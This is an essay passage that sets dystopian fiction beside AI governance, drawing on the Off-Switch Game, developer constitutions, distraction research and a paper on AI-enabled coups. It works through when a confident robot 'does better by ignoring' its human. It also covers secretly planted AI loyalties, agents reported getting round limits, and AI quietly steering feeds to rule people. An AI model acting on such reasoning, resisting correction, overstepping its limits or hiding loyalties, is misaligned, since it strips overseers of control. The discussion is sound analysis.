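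It also matters whether safety is a limit on what the AI does or a goal it pursues. A robot that only has to avoid injuring Frank can leave him his skates, but one that must guard him from harm has to come into his bedroom and take them. Asimov's First Law includes both requirements, since it forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and the AI's goal mentions only some of them. They identified the conditions under which an AI that keeps pursuing the incomplete goal eventually makes the person worse off without limit. One remedy in the model is to let the person revise the goal over time.

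This remedy works only if the AI is corrigible and lets her make the change. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, examines when an AI would want to be corrigible, and its reasoning can be applied to Aurora's needles.

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 70% chance that taking the needles would make her better off by 10, and a 30% chance that it would make her worse off by 20. If it just takes them, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks first, and she knows whether losing them would make her better off, she agrees only when it would. The expected gain is then 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot has a reason to ask.

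If the robot is certain that she would be better off, both options are worth 10 and it has no reason to ask. If it also believes that she would wrongly refuse half the time, asking is worth only 5, so it does better by ignoring her. The humanoids hold both beliefs, since they are sure of the Directive and think people who object to it can't tell good from evil.

A real AI's uncertainty may not last. A robot that learns more about Aurora every day will eventually become sure of what is good for her, and then it will no longer have this reason to ask.

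### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The leading developers have tried to avoid writing a Prime Directive. According to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. The humanoids' slogan is nine words long. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules, partly because it worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't suit the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

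Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic also sees real disadvantages in needless caution. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* call for giving users as much freedom as is safe and discourage moralising. Both companies want their models to be more protective of someone who may be suicidal.

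Anthropic reverses Sledge's ranking on correction. It wants Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over nearly everything else, including Claude's own ethical views. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining and shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and Claude might have bad values without knowing it. Similarly, OpenAI rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals for its models.

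These instructions separate refusing to commit crimes from resisting change, which Sledge combined. He could have built robots that refused to commit crimes but let people change them, though the soldiers could then have removed the refusal. Anthropic accepts a version of this risk. It tells Claude to refuse to help anybody, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but somebody who controlled the model could still retrain it. Outside checks on the company would have to prevent that.

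The documents also describe how the companies want their AI to behave, and it doesn't always behave that way. Developers reported several cases in 2026 of AI agents getting round limits on what they were allowed to do.

### Amodei's version of the good but unfree life

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 20,000-word essay a few days after the constitution, warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Fortune, 2026). Most of the dangers he discusses are violent or economic, such as biological weapons and mass unemployment.

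But Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also briefly raises a possibility close to Williamson's. An AI might watch people all the time and tell them exactly what to do and say. They would live well by ordinary standards, but without freedom or pride in what they had achieved. He thinks part of the answer is to make sure AI systems care about people's long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse.

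This is a softer arrangement than Underhill's, since the AI only gives advice. A man who always takes the advice may never be forbidden anything. He might even ask for more advice, because it keeps turning out to be right. UIC Law Library's commentary on the essay contrasts a sovereign citizen with "a well-cared-for pet". The man who follows advice resembles the pet, except that he could still ignore the advice.

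Amodei's remedy is sensible, but Sledge would have agreed with it. He thought he had built machines that served people's long-term interests, and for years he was happy with them. If the makers can be sincerely wrong about what thoughtful people would endorse, people also need to be able to change the AI afterwards.

### What it would take to build the humanoids

The kind of protection Williamson describes needs an AI with a fixed aim, great power and no way for people to change it. None of these conditions fully holds in October 2026.

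Today's leading models don't have a single fixed aim. Their developers train them on many kinds of examples and revise their instructions every few months. Chatbots come closest to the Prime Directive when they refuse a harmless request because a word in it sounded dangerous. This is annoying, but the user can ask another chatbot.

Power is the condition that is changing fastest. AI does not yet run the police, the banks or the courts, though people in all three use it. Amodei thinks that if progress continues at its current pace, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, though he says this is not certain, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even then, somebody would have to hand the jobs over to AI, as Aurora does in Williamson's story when she accepts a free trial.

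People can still change the models too, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. But when developers publish a model for anyone to download, they can't recall the copies, and anybody with the skill can alter one. Sledge feared that kind of misuse, but he ended up with roughly the opposite problem, robots that nobody could alter.

The appeal of safety could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to amend AI even though nobody designed a lock like Sledge's. Suppose that AI drivers became ten times safer than human ones. Insurers would raise premiums for human drivers until only rich enthusiasts could afford them, and car makers would stop fitting steering wheels. A parliament could reverse this, but the longer it waited, the fewer voters would know how to drive.

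If all three conditions held, protection would work better than conditioning or comfort at controlling people who resist. The woman who wants her vote back could refuse the ruler's drugs and close its companion app, but she couldn't refuse a humanoid that drove every car and opened every door. The humanoids would also have a reason to deny her the vote, because she might use it to change the Prime Directive, which they protect before they protect her.

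## Distraction: Postman's case for Huxley over Orwell

The humanoids keep people indoors by removing their door knobs. Huxley thought rulers would eventually find this kind of control a waste of effort, and he told George Orwell so in 1949.

Huxley, who had taught Orwell French at Eton, received a copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from Orwell's publishers. He replied on 21 October 1949 in a letter that the culture website Open Culture reprints in full. He called the novel profoundly important but doubted its forecast. One of Orwell's Party officials describes the future as a boot stamping on a human face forever, but Huxley thought a ruling class would look for "less arduous and wasteful ways of governing". He had already argued in his 1946 foreword to *Brave New World* that infant conditioning could serve this purpose. In the letter he added drug-assisted hypnosis, and predicted that within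 a generation rulers would find the two more efficient than clubs and prisons, and just as satisfying to the lust for power.

Huxley thought the world had so far escaped rule by hypnosis partly through luck. Respectable scientists had ignored hypnosis for 150 years, and Freud, who was bad at it, had discouraged other psychiatrists from using it. Huxley believed barbiturates could now make even stubborn people suggestible. This part of his forecast has held up poorly, since governments still use prisons and have shown little interest in hypnosis.

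Huxley didn't mention entertainment in the letter, but he discussed it in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), where he criticized the views of Thomas Jefferson and the philosopher James Mill. Both men believed that a literate people with a free press could govern themselves, and they worried about whether the press would print truth or falsehood. Huxley thought they had overlooked "man's almost infinite appetite for distractions" and so had not foreseen an industry that mostly sold things too irrelevant for their truth to matter.

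Huxley argued that for most of history people could not satisfy their appetite for distraction. Christmas came once a year, and the nearest thing to a local cinema was the parish church, whose services he thought rather monotonous. Imperial Rome came closest to modern conditions, but even Romans could not watch entertainment at home all day. Huxley feared that people who spent most of their time absorbed in sport and soap operas would find it hard to resist anyone who wanted to control them.

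### Postman's contrast

Neil Postman built a book on this idea. It began as a talk at the 1984 Frankfurt Book Fair, which had taken Orwell as its theme. Americans were congratulating themselves that year on having avoided Big Brother, and Postman, in the foreword to *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, argued that they had been watching for the wrong danger. He set the two novelists against each other point by point:

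| | What Orwell feared | What Huxley feared |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Somebody will ban them | Nobody will want to read one |
| Information | Rulers will keep it from us | We will get so much that we become passive and self-absorbed |
| Truth | Rulers will conceal it | It will get lost among trivial things |
| Culture | It will become captive | It will become trivial |
| Means of control | Pain | Pleasure |
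| What will ruin us | Things we hate | Things we love |

Postman's contrast doesn't fit the novels very well. Huxley's World State does ban books. Mustapha Mond keeps a Bible locked in a safe, and he forbids publication of a biology paper because it might lead people to doubt that happiness is the purpose of life. The citizens don't want to read Shakespeare, but they also have no way to get a copy.

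Orwell's state also relies on entertainment, more than Postman's readers might guess. The police terror in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* falls mainly on Party members. The proles make up about 85% of the population, and most have no telescreen at home. The Ministry of Truth supplies them with newspapers full of sport, crime and astrology, with sex films, and with sentimental songs composed by a machine called a versificator. Films, football, beer and gambling take up most of their attention, and the Party finds them easy to control. They follow the state lottery passionately, though most of the winners of its big prizes do not exist. One Party slogan is "Proles and animals are free". The Thought Police send agents among them to kill the few who look dangerous, but for most of its people Oceania is closer to a shabby soft dystopia than to the dystopia Postman describes.

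Orwell's Party terrorises its officials because it expects any successful rebellion to come from people like them. Huxley noticed the opposite arrangement in the Soviet Union of 1958, where the state paid scientists and engineers well and let them think more or less as they liked within their fields, while it controlled poorer people mostly through punishment. So a ruler might amuse some people and frighten others, depending on whom it has reason to fear. Postman's contrast is still useful if we treat it as one between two methods that a government can use separately or together.

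### What each medium is good for

Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) starts from the claim that the way people communicate limits what they can say. His example is smoke signals. He guesses that the Cherokee never used them for philosophy, since a philosopher would have run out of wood or blankets long before reaching his second axiom.

By the same reasoning, print suits argument. A page of prose has to assert something, and readers can go back over it to look for contradictions. Postman thought this trained Americans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow long chains of reasoning and wait patiently for a conclusion.

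The telegraph then filled newspapers with distant fires, floods and wars. In *Walden*, Henry David Thoreau had joked that the first news to reach America through a transatlantic cable would be that Princess Adelaide had the whooping cough. Postman took the joke seriously, because people in Ohio could do nothing about a princess's cough or about most of the other news they now read. He called the relation between what people hear and what they can do about it the information–action ratio. He asked his readers how often the morning news had changed their plans for the day, and thought that most would answer hardly ever, apart from the weather forecast. They formed opinions about the news, and polls, for example, turned those opinions into more news that they could do nothing about.

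Suppose a farmer hears ten pieces of news a week and can act on five of them. After the telegraph arrives, her newspaper offers 200 items a week, of which she can act on six. The ratio of all news to useful news has risen from 2 to 1 to about 33 to 1, but she has one more useful item than before. She is worse off only if she can't find the useful items. If she has time for 40 items a week and they reach her at random, she will see an average of 40 × 6/200 = 1.2 useful ones. So the harm comes from limited attention combined with poor sorting, and whoever does the sorting has a great deal of influence.

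Postman thought television made this worse by turning every subject into a show. He objected that news, religion, politics and education all had to become entertaining to get on television at all, though he had no objection to entertaining programmes themselves. A newsreader describes several minutes of murder and disaster and then cheerfully invites viewers to join him tomorrow. Postman thought viewers accept this because the music, banter and commercials have already led them not to take any of it seriously. He quoted Robert MacNeil, a respected news anchor, who said the job included keeping everything brief and avoiding complexity.

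Postman therefore thought television did least harm when it showed junk, and that we would be better off if it got worse. He disliked *Sesame Street*, which he thought taught children to love television rather than school.

Postman argued that nobody planned this. He saw "no conspiracy" among broadcasters, who were only making what looked good on a screen. He wrote that tyrants had always known that amusements calm people down, but still relied on censors because they assumed that the public could tell serious talk from entertainment and cared about the difference. They would not have needed censors if all political talk had become a kind of joke.

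### Was print ever that good?

Postman's evidence is mostly anecdotes and quotations, and counterexamples are easy to find. In 1963 television showed police in Birmingham, Alabama, turning dogs and fire hoses on black demonstrators, many of them children. The pictures shocked viewers who had ignored written arguments against segregation for years, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the next year. A defender of Postman could answer that the campaigners made the argument in churches, pamphlets and courts, and television only gave them an audience, but that was still a fairly large contribution.

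Postman also idealized the age of print. In 1835 the New York *Sun* sold a lot of papers by reporting that an astronomer had seen people with bat wings on the Moon. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Jefferson, as Huxley pointed out, complained that nothing in a newspaper could be believed.

Postman has an answer to some of these objections. He grants that writers in a print culture lie and contradict themselves, and that readers fail to notice, but he claims that people in such a culture count these things as mistakes. A reader could catch the *Sun* in a lie, and the lie would then embarrass the paper, but it is hard to say what it would mean to refute a handsome candidate's smile. This is a good reply to the charge that print was full of lies, but a weaker one to the charge of nostalgia, because Postman would also have to show that ordinary readers,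 and not just the sort of people who left diaries, did much checking.

Since 2009, three teams of economists and political scientists have tested whether entertainment makes people easier to rule.

### Uncensored internet in Beijing

*The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* (Chen and Yang, 2019) takes its question from Postman. If China's censorship works as Orwell would expect, students should rush to read banned news as soon as they can get it, but if Huxley and Postman are right, they won't bother.

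In a draft from 2018, Chen and Yang describe recruiting 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015. They set aside 331 who already used software to get around China's internet filter, and randomly gave two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools. Some of these students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters that described foreign news sites and then through four rounds of quizzes that paid $2.50 for a right answer. Students could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

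Free access alone did almost nothing. Only 55% of the students who got just the tool activated it, while 86% of those who won a free account on a video-streaming site activated the account within a week. Students who used the tool actively spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, with Google and YouTube at the top of the list, but fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites. Fear of surveillance does not seem to explain this. The students knew the researchers were logging their activity, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the tool to look at pornography at least once.

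The newsletters alone had little effect, so the students had not simply been unaware that foreign news existed. But the quizzes raised reading of the *New York Times* among students who had activated the tool to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with about 13 minutes for paying American subscribers. Reading stayed up after the payments stopped, and rose sharply in weeks with a big banned story, such as the Panama Papers. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

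Reading foreign news also changed the students' views. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, students newly exposed to it reported 21% less trust in the government and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to protest.

This result supports Huxley less clearly than it first appears to. Excluding the 331 existing users left out many of the students who most wanted uncensored information. At the better university, 22% of students had already got the software themselves. The remaining students had grown up with censorship, and Chen and Yang think they underestimated the value of foreign news because they had never been able to try it. If so, censorship produced the lack of interest, and Postman was wrong to suppose that a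 government could get it without censoring.

A government that blocks entertainment can lead people to other material it has banned. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts on China's sudden blocking of Instagram in September 2014. Many users got software to bypass the block so they could keep looking at photographs, and then started reading other banned sites for the first time.

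### Western television in East Germany

East Germany is a cleaner test of whether entertainment makes people more content with their rulers. Most East Germans could pick up West German television. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that it increased support for the East German regime, although many scholars had assumed that it helped bring communism down.

Kern and Hainmueller used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. Comparing viewers of West German television with non-viewers would have proved little, since people who disliked the regime might have been keener to watch. They therefore used geography as a natural experiment. The Dresden district lay behind hills, too far from the western transmitters, and 64% of the people surveyed there never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.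 Kern and Hainmueller divided the difference in support for the regime between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in the share of people who watched.

For example, among those who answered the question, about 98% outside Dresden watched at least sometimes, compared with about 32% in Dresden, a gap of 66 percentage points. If average support were 0.1 higher outside Dresden, on a scale from 1 to 4, the effect of watching on someone who watched because she could get a signal would be 0.1/0.66, or about 0.15. The actual estimates, adjusted for age, sex and parents' occupations, ran from about 0.19 to 0.26, an increase in support of 11% to 15%.

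This method works only if Dresden was otherwise like the rest of the country. Kern and Hainmueller compared housing, consumer spending, pollution and votes in the 1946 elections, and found nothing that set Dresden apart. East Germans rarely moved house, so viewers had not relocated to get the signal.

The most likely explanation is that people watched for fun. Access to West German television raised their satisfaction with their free time by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Western programmes may also have put some viewers off capitalism by showing crime and unemployment, but the evidence for that was weaker.

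People's behaviour pointed the same way. An East German could lose her job for applying to emigrate, so applications are a fairly reliable sign of discontent. In the counties of the Dresden district with no Western signal, about 6 people per thousand applied each year, against 2.8 in counties with some signal. After residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, local officials told their superiors that attitudes had improved and that everybody had withdrawn their applications to leave. These officials wanted to keep the dish and may have exaggerated. Still, in August 1988 the country's leaders legalised private dishes almost completely, and they apparently considered building relay stations to bring Western television to Dresden.

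Fifteen months later the Berlin Wall fell. Some of the largest protests took place in Leipzig, which had good reception of West German television. So entertainment made the regime measurably more tolerable, but this did not save it once people saw a real chance of change. Western television does not seem to have driven the uprising either. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, found no evidence that it had played an important part in mobilising the protesters.

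Hartmann's dissertation on the same gap in reception shows that the news got through too. It reports that access to Western television made East Germans more worried about pollution, which their government played down, and affected how likely they were to join environmental groups. Kern and Hainmueller measured the net effect, so a viewer could have enjoyed the thrillers, felt better about life and still become more worried about pollution.

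### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, studied the long-term effects of entertainment television on viewers. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, showed only entertainment and reached different parts of Italy at different times. People who could watch it early were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and the effect lasted for five elections.

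Places with early reception later also gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a rival party whose leader was a former comedian, which suggests that viewers weren't simply grateful to the owner. The effect was concentrated among the very young and the elderly, who watched the most. Those who had watched as children grew up to be less civic-minded and did worse on tests of cognitive skills. Durante and colleagues think this made them more open to populist rhetoric in general.

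Postman would have recognised these viewers, but they differ somewhat from the public he feared because they still voted. Years of light entertainment seem to have made them easier for a certain kind of politician to win over. That might worry a ruler who wanted a docile public, because the next entertainer could win over the same viewers.

### Feeds, synthetic video and chatbots

The broadcasters Postman wrote about had to show everyone the same thing. A recommendation feed, the endless list of posts and videos in a social media app, uses AI to choose items for each person, so it could find all six useful items among the farmer's 200. But companies mostly train feeds to keep people looking, and there is no reason to expect that what keeps her looking will be something she can act on.

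The better recent evidence suggests that feeds do more than distract. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the algorithmic feed made them use the app more and shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. The algorithm showed them fewer posts from traditional news organisations and more from activists. Moving people back to the chronological feed did not reverse the shift, partly because they still followed activists they had started following on the algorithmic feed. This looks more like Italy than like East Germany, because the platform was political as well as amusing.

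Orwell's versificator now more or less exists. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and a few days later OpenAI released Sora, an app that let users make such videos and put themselves and their friends in them. OpenAI reported a million downloads in under five days. Downloads measure curiosity rather than habit, and they don't show whether AI-generated video holds people's attention any better than human-made video. There was already far more of the latter than anyone could watch. But AI does make video cheaper to produce. A network had to pay writers and actors, so it needed a large audience for each show, whereas a generated show can have an audience of one.

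Chatbots are a harder case for Postman's theory. They work mainly in text, the medium he trusted, and they answer the questions people ask. Somebody who reads about a change to housing benefit can ask whether it affects her and what she should do about it. That would greatly improve her information–action ratio.

This holds only if the answer is right. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how the leading AI assistants answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably out of date. Few people relied on chatbots for news at the time. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey across dozens of countries, 7% of people said they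 used one for news every week, as did 15% of those under 25.

### Distraction with and without a ruler

A public can become distracted without a ruler causing it. Television producers and app designers have supplied distraction for decades to make money, and people have gone along because they enjoy it. If AI came to govern a society by small steps, the public would probably already be distracted and dependent.

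A ruling AI would have reason to keep things that way. Entertainment is cheap, people ask for it, and the East German and Instagram cases suggest interrupting it is dangerous. The AI would not have to ban anything. If it controlled the sorting, it could leave the six useful items on the list of 200, where anybody could look them up but very few people would.

Distraction can't control someone who is paying attention. The woman who wants her vote back already knows what she wants to read, like the 331 students who had found their own way around the filter before Chen and Yang's study. The people who could switch the AI off are probably not distracted either, since their jobs require them to pay attention to it. The AI would have to control them another way, much as Orwell's Party uses terror on its officials and football to distract everybody else.

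Distraction would still leave her with few allies. In Beijing, when a student who read foreign news learned of a censored event, her roommate was only about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang calculated that at this rate the news would not spread through the student population, even if the government let many more students have the software. They also calculated that if every student got both the software and the encouragement, enough of them would start reading for the whole student population to become informed.

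The encouragement was a few newsletters and at most ten dollars each. Yang told the American Economic Association what this means for opponents of censorship: "We need to tell people where to look." But if so little encouragement can end people's lack of interest, a ruler who depends on that lack of interest has to make sure nobody can encourage them. An AI that supplied everyone's feed and assistant could do this quietly, by never suggesting the article and by hiding the newsletter among the other 199 items. It would then be censoring people, even if it let them watch anything else they wanted.

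## Force in reserve: what comfortable regimes do with people who refuse

A ruler can hide an article from most people, but not from someone who already knows they want to read it. The America that Postman describes has no plan for such people, because nobody is in charge of it. The fictional states all have a plan, and it is much harsher than anything most of their citizens experience.

### Homelessness

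In "The Machine Stops", the authorities punish people with Homelessness, which means expelling them to the surface without a respirator, where the air kills them. When Kuno tells his mother that the Committee has threatened him with it, she can't see why, because visiting the surface is legal and anyone can ask for a respirator and an Egression-permit. The Committee objected because Kuno had found "a way of my own", climbing an old ventilation shaft instead of going through the Machine.

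In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything, also catches fugitives, so no police have to look for Kuno. After he removes some tiles from a railway tunnel, the Apparatus closes the gap. Long white worms then come up the shaft and clear the hollow where he is standing of everything that will move, including brushwood, ferns and Kuno himself. A woman who lives on the surface comes to help him, and a worm pierces her throat.

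The bones of people whom the authorities expelled after the Great Rebellion lie around the exits. Forster doesn't describe the rebellion, but Vashti knows that the bones are there "for our edification". Few people see them by her time, since hardly anybody goes up to the surface and air-ship passengers keep the blinds down, but everyone remembers the punishment, which is called Homelessness. When the beds fail, people whom comfort has made feeble still shout for Homelessness and death for whoever is meddling with the Machine.

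### A war, two massacres and some islands

In Huxley's novel, Mustapha Mond tells his students that the World State began after the Nine Years' War, with its anthrax bombs and poisoned water supplies, and the economic collapse that followed. He says people had to choose between World Control and destruction. He later adds that by then they were ready to let the state control even their appetites, for the sake of a quiet life.

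In *Brave New World*, the state machine-gunned the Simple Lifers at Golders Green. It also gassed two thousand "culture fans" at the British Museum, because people who sit and read don't buy much. Mond says the killings led the Controllers to rely on conditioning and sleep-teaching instead of force. They also closed the museums, blew up monuments and suppressed every book from before the year 150 of their calendar.

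Mond's conclusion is a bit too convenient. Force failed to make people buy things, but it may well have got rid of the people who would have taught their children to object to the conditioning. The slower methods also took decades to work, and somebody had to keep order until then.

By the time *Brave New World* takes place, the state rarely kills anyone. At the hospital riot, some of the police carry water pistols full of anaesthetic. One of them uses his on Bernard for making too much noise, and the sergeant politely asks the others whether they will come quietly.

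Mond then sends Bernard and his friend Helmholtz Watson, a propaganda writer who wants to write something better, to live on islands. Bernard begs on his knees, and three footmen carry him off for a dose of soma vapour. Mond thinks he is being silly, because the islands hold the most interesting people in the world, who are too independent to fit in anywhere else. Mond nearly went to one himself as a young physicist, but chose a place on the Controllers' Council. Helmholtz asks for a bad climate, which he thinks will help his writing, and gets the Falklands. Mond remarks that without the islands he would presumably have to put all such people in the lethal chamber.

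The state has these misfits because it needs some citizens who can think. Mond explains that Alphas must be able to make choices within limits, and that a whole society of them would fall apart. The Controllers once tested this by settling 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus. Nobody wanted the dull jobs, and within six years they were fighting a civil war. After 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

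Cyprus is Mond's best evidence that people need castes and a ruler, but it is hard to reconcile with his praise of the islands. If clever people can't live together without a ruler, the exiles should be killing one another too, unless somebody is governing them. If they are getting on well without a ruler, the trouble on Cyprus may have come from how the Controllers had conditioned its settlers. Huxley never shows the exiles' islands, so we can't tell.

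### Surgery

In Zamyatin's *We*, the One State relies first on ordinary terror and later on an operation on the brain. The narrator, an engineer named D-503, falls in love with I-330, a woman in a group that plans to overthrow the state. As unrest spreads, the government orders everyone to undergo the Great Operation, which uses X-rays to destroy the part of the brain that produces imagination. Officials tie D-503 to a table and operate on him. He then goes calmly to the dictator, called the Benefactor, and reveals all he knows about the plot. He watches the state torture I-330 by suffocation and is slightly surprised that she won't talk.

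The humanoids operate on people one at a time. After Sledge's weapon fails and he collapses, they treat him in hospital, and Underhill finds him healthy, cheerful and without his memories. According to Writing Atlas' summary of *With Folded Hands*, they say a brain tumour had made Sledge believe he was their creator. So the operation ends his resistance and removes the best witness against them, and Sledge himself will now vouch for their account.

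On the drive home, a humanoid notices that Underhill looks upset, and he hurriedly insists that he is perfectly happy and doesn't need an operation. Because anyone who complains risks surgery, everyone will claim to be content, and the humanoids can no longer find out whether people are happy by listening to what they say. Underhill also sits still because he is afraid, which makes his world much less soft than the advertising booklet suggested.

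The four states compare as follows:

| | Whom the rulers single out | How they find them | What they do | Who remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster's Machine | People who act without the Machine or won't worship it | The repair system reacts to damage | Expel them to die on the surface | Survivors on the surface |
| Huxley's World State | Clever people who want truth, art or solitude | Colleagues and officials report them | Exile them, with sedation if necessary | The islanders, and the people on the reservations |
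| Zamyatin's One State | Rebels, and finally everybody | Glass walls and secret police | Torture and execute rebels, and operate on everybody else | People living beyond the wall |
| Williamson's humanoids | Anyone unhappy or dangerous to the Prime Directive | A humanoid in every home, all run by one brain | Operate on them | Nobody, once the humanoids reach every planet |

### Whether anyone is left

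How long each order can last depends a great deal on who remains outside it. As Kuno dies, he tells his mother, Vashti, that he has met people on the surface, whom he calls the Homeless, "hiding in the mist and the ferns" until the Machine's civilisation ends. Vashti had admitted that a few expelled rebels crawled away, though she was sure they died. Forster doesn't say whether the Homeless include such rebels or their descendants, but expulsion may have helped to found the population that outlives the Machine.

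Huxley's islands make the World State safer, because exile removes the people who might lead a revolt. But they also preserve a group of scientists and writers who can think for themselves and could build something else if the World State collapsed.

Real exiles can cause trouble for the government that expelled them. In 1983 East Germany forced the dissident Roland Jahn onto a train to the West. From West Berlin he supplied friends in East Germany with video equipment, and two of them secretly filmed the large march in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. West German television showed the footage the next day. Mond would presumably keep cameras off the islands to prevent this.

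In *We*, D-503's former lover O-90 escapes beyond the wall while pregnant. The novel ends with part of the wall down and the fighting still going on.

Only Williamson's order seems to leave no way out. Sledge found refuge from the humanoids for about fifty years, but they kept arriving. In the Astounding Science Fiction text, one of them tells Underhill that their brain on Wing IV never "dies or sleeps or forgets". If that is true, the order won't decay as Forster's Machine did, and even if it did, no outsiders would be left to survive it. Its weak point is that a single brain runs everything, but Sledge, who knew how to attack that brain, no longer remembers wanting to.

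### Guards who can refuse

Huxley and Zamyatin give their states human enforcers, and there is always a risk that human enforcers won't obey. In Huxley's hospital riot, the recorded voice that begs the Deltas to be happy and good is so touching that the policemen's eyes fill with tears behind their gas masks. They recover and carry on, but real enforcers don't always. On the night of the Leipzig march, the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militia. Some militiamen had refused to take part, and in the end the local commanders let about 70,000 people walk past.

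In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check. Their online summary starts from the premise that even dictators rely on other people. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, so if enough of them refuse an order, it is not carried out. But if AI systems become better than the best human experts at things like planning, weapons development and cyberattacks, a leader could replace the people who might refuse. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that established democracies would not be safe.

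They describe three things that would make such a coup easier:

- The AI workforce might be loyal to one person at the top of an institution. A human officer usually swears loyalty to a constitution or a country, and at least some officers mean it.
- The AI might have a secret loyalty that somebody put there during development. An army could buy a system, test it for years and never happen on the situation that reveals whom it really obeys.
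- A few people might have the strongest systems to themselves, so nobody else could defend against them.

The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) covers several routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on their power without using force.

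Replacing people with AI could make a crackdown much more likely to go ahead, even if the AI is no more obedient than each person it replaces. Suppose a crackdown fails if any one of 20 commanders refuses, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Now suppose 20 copies of one AI system replace them, and the system also has a 95% chance of obeying. The copies will probably all make the same decision, so the crackdown goes ahead about 95% of the time.

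Real commanders don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do, so 36% is too low. But AI gives the ruler another advantage, because he can test the system in a thousand simulated crackdowns beforehand and retrain it until it obeys every time. A general who asked his officers to rehearse shooting the public would reveal the plan.

Davidson and colleagues describe coups that leave a person in charge, but their argument carries over easily to rule by AI. If a president no longer needs human soldiers, neither does an AI that governs, and a secret loyalty could be to the AI itself. The argument also holds without a plot. A government might replace its riot police with machines because they are cheaper and no officers get hurt, and find years later that nobody is left who could refuse an order.

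### How good was the check?

Human guards were never a very reliable check on rulers. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and other units cleared the streets and killed at least hundreds of people. In Huxley's novel, somebody must have worked the machine guns at Golders Green. But guards can be useful even if they rarely refuse, because a ruler who is unsure of them will avoid giving some orders. Those cases leave little trace in the history books. He also has to keep his guards paid and reasonably happy, which spreads power a little.

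Davidson himself raises a stronger objection. He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that people could build AI systems to keep the balance of power. These systems would follow the law rather than obey a chief executive or a president, and they would report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such a system might refuse more dependably than a human officer, because nobody could threaten its family. The 20 copies in the calculation would then all refuse together.

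An AI that follows the law will also enforce a bad one, so an elected leader could change the law before using it. Somebody must also supervise the AI. One reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* suggested, without quite endorsing the idea, that cynical leaders might use the safeguards as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies.

If one person can retrain the AI, its refusals last only as long as he likes them. If nobody can, its rule is as tamper-proof as the humanoids'. The sensible arrangement is somewhere in between, perhaps with several institutions that must all agree to any change, but they would have to set it up before they needed it.

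### Finding people is easier than pleasing them

AI can't yet replace the people who use force on the street, though some machines help them. Williamson's operation doesn't exist either. The closest real procedure was the lobotomy, which was in fashion when he wrote. American surgeons performed tens of thousands, and many patients came out apathetic and unable to work. That would be wasteful for a ruler who needed workers, but might not be for one whose machines did the work.

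Surveillance is much closer to being automated. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for some 16 million people, or about one for every 180. Much of their work was listening, reading and filing, which AI can do cheaply. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. It flagged people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, and officers then investigated them. It would probably have flagged Kuno too, for finding his own way out.

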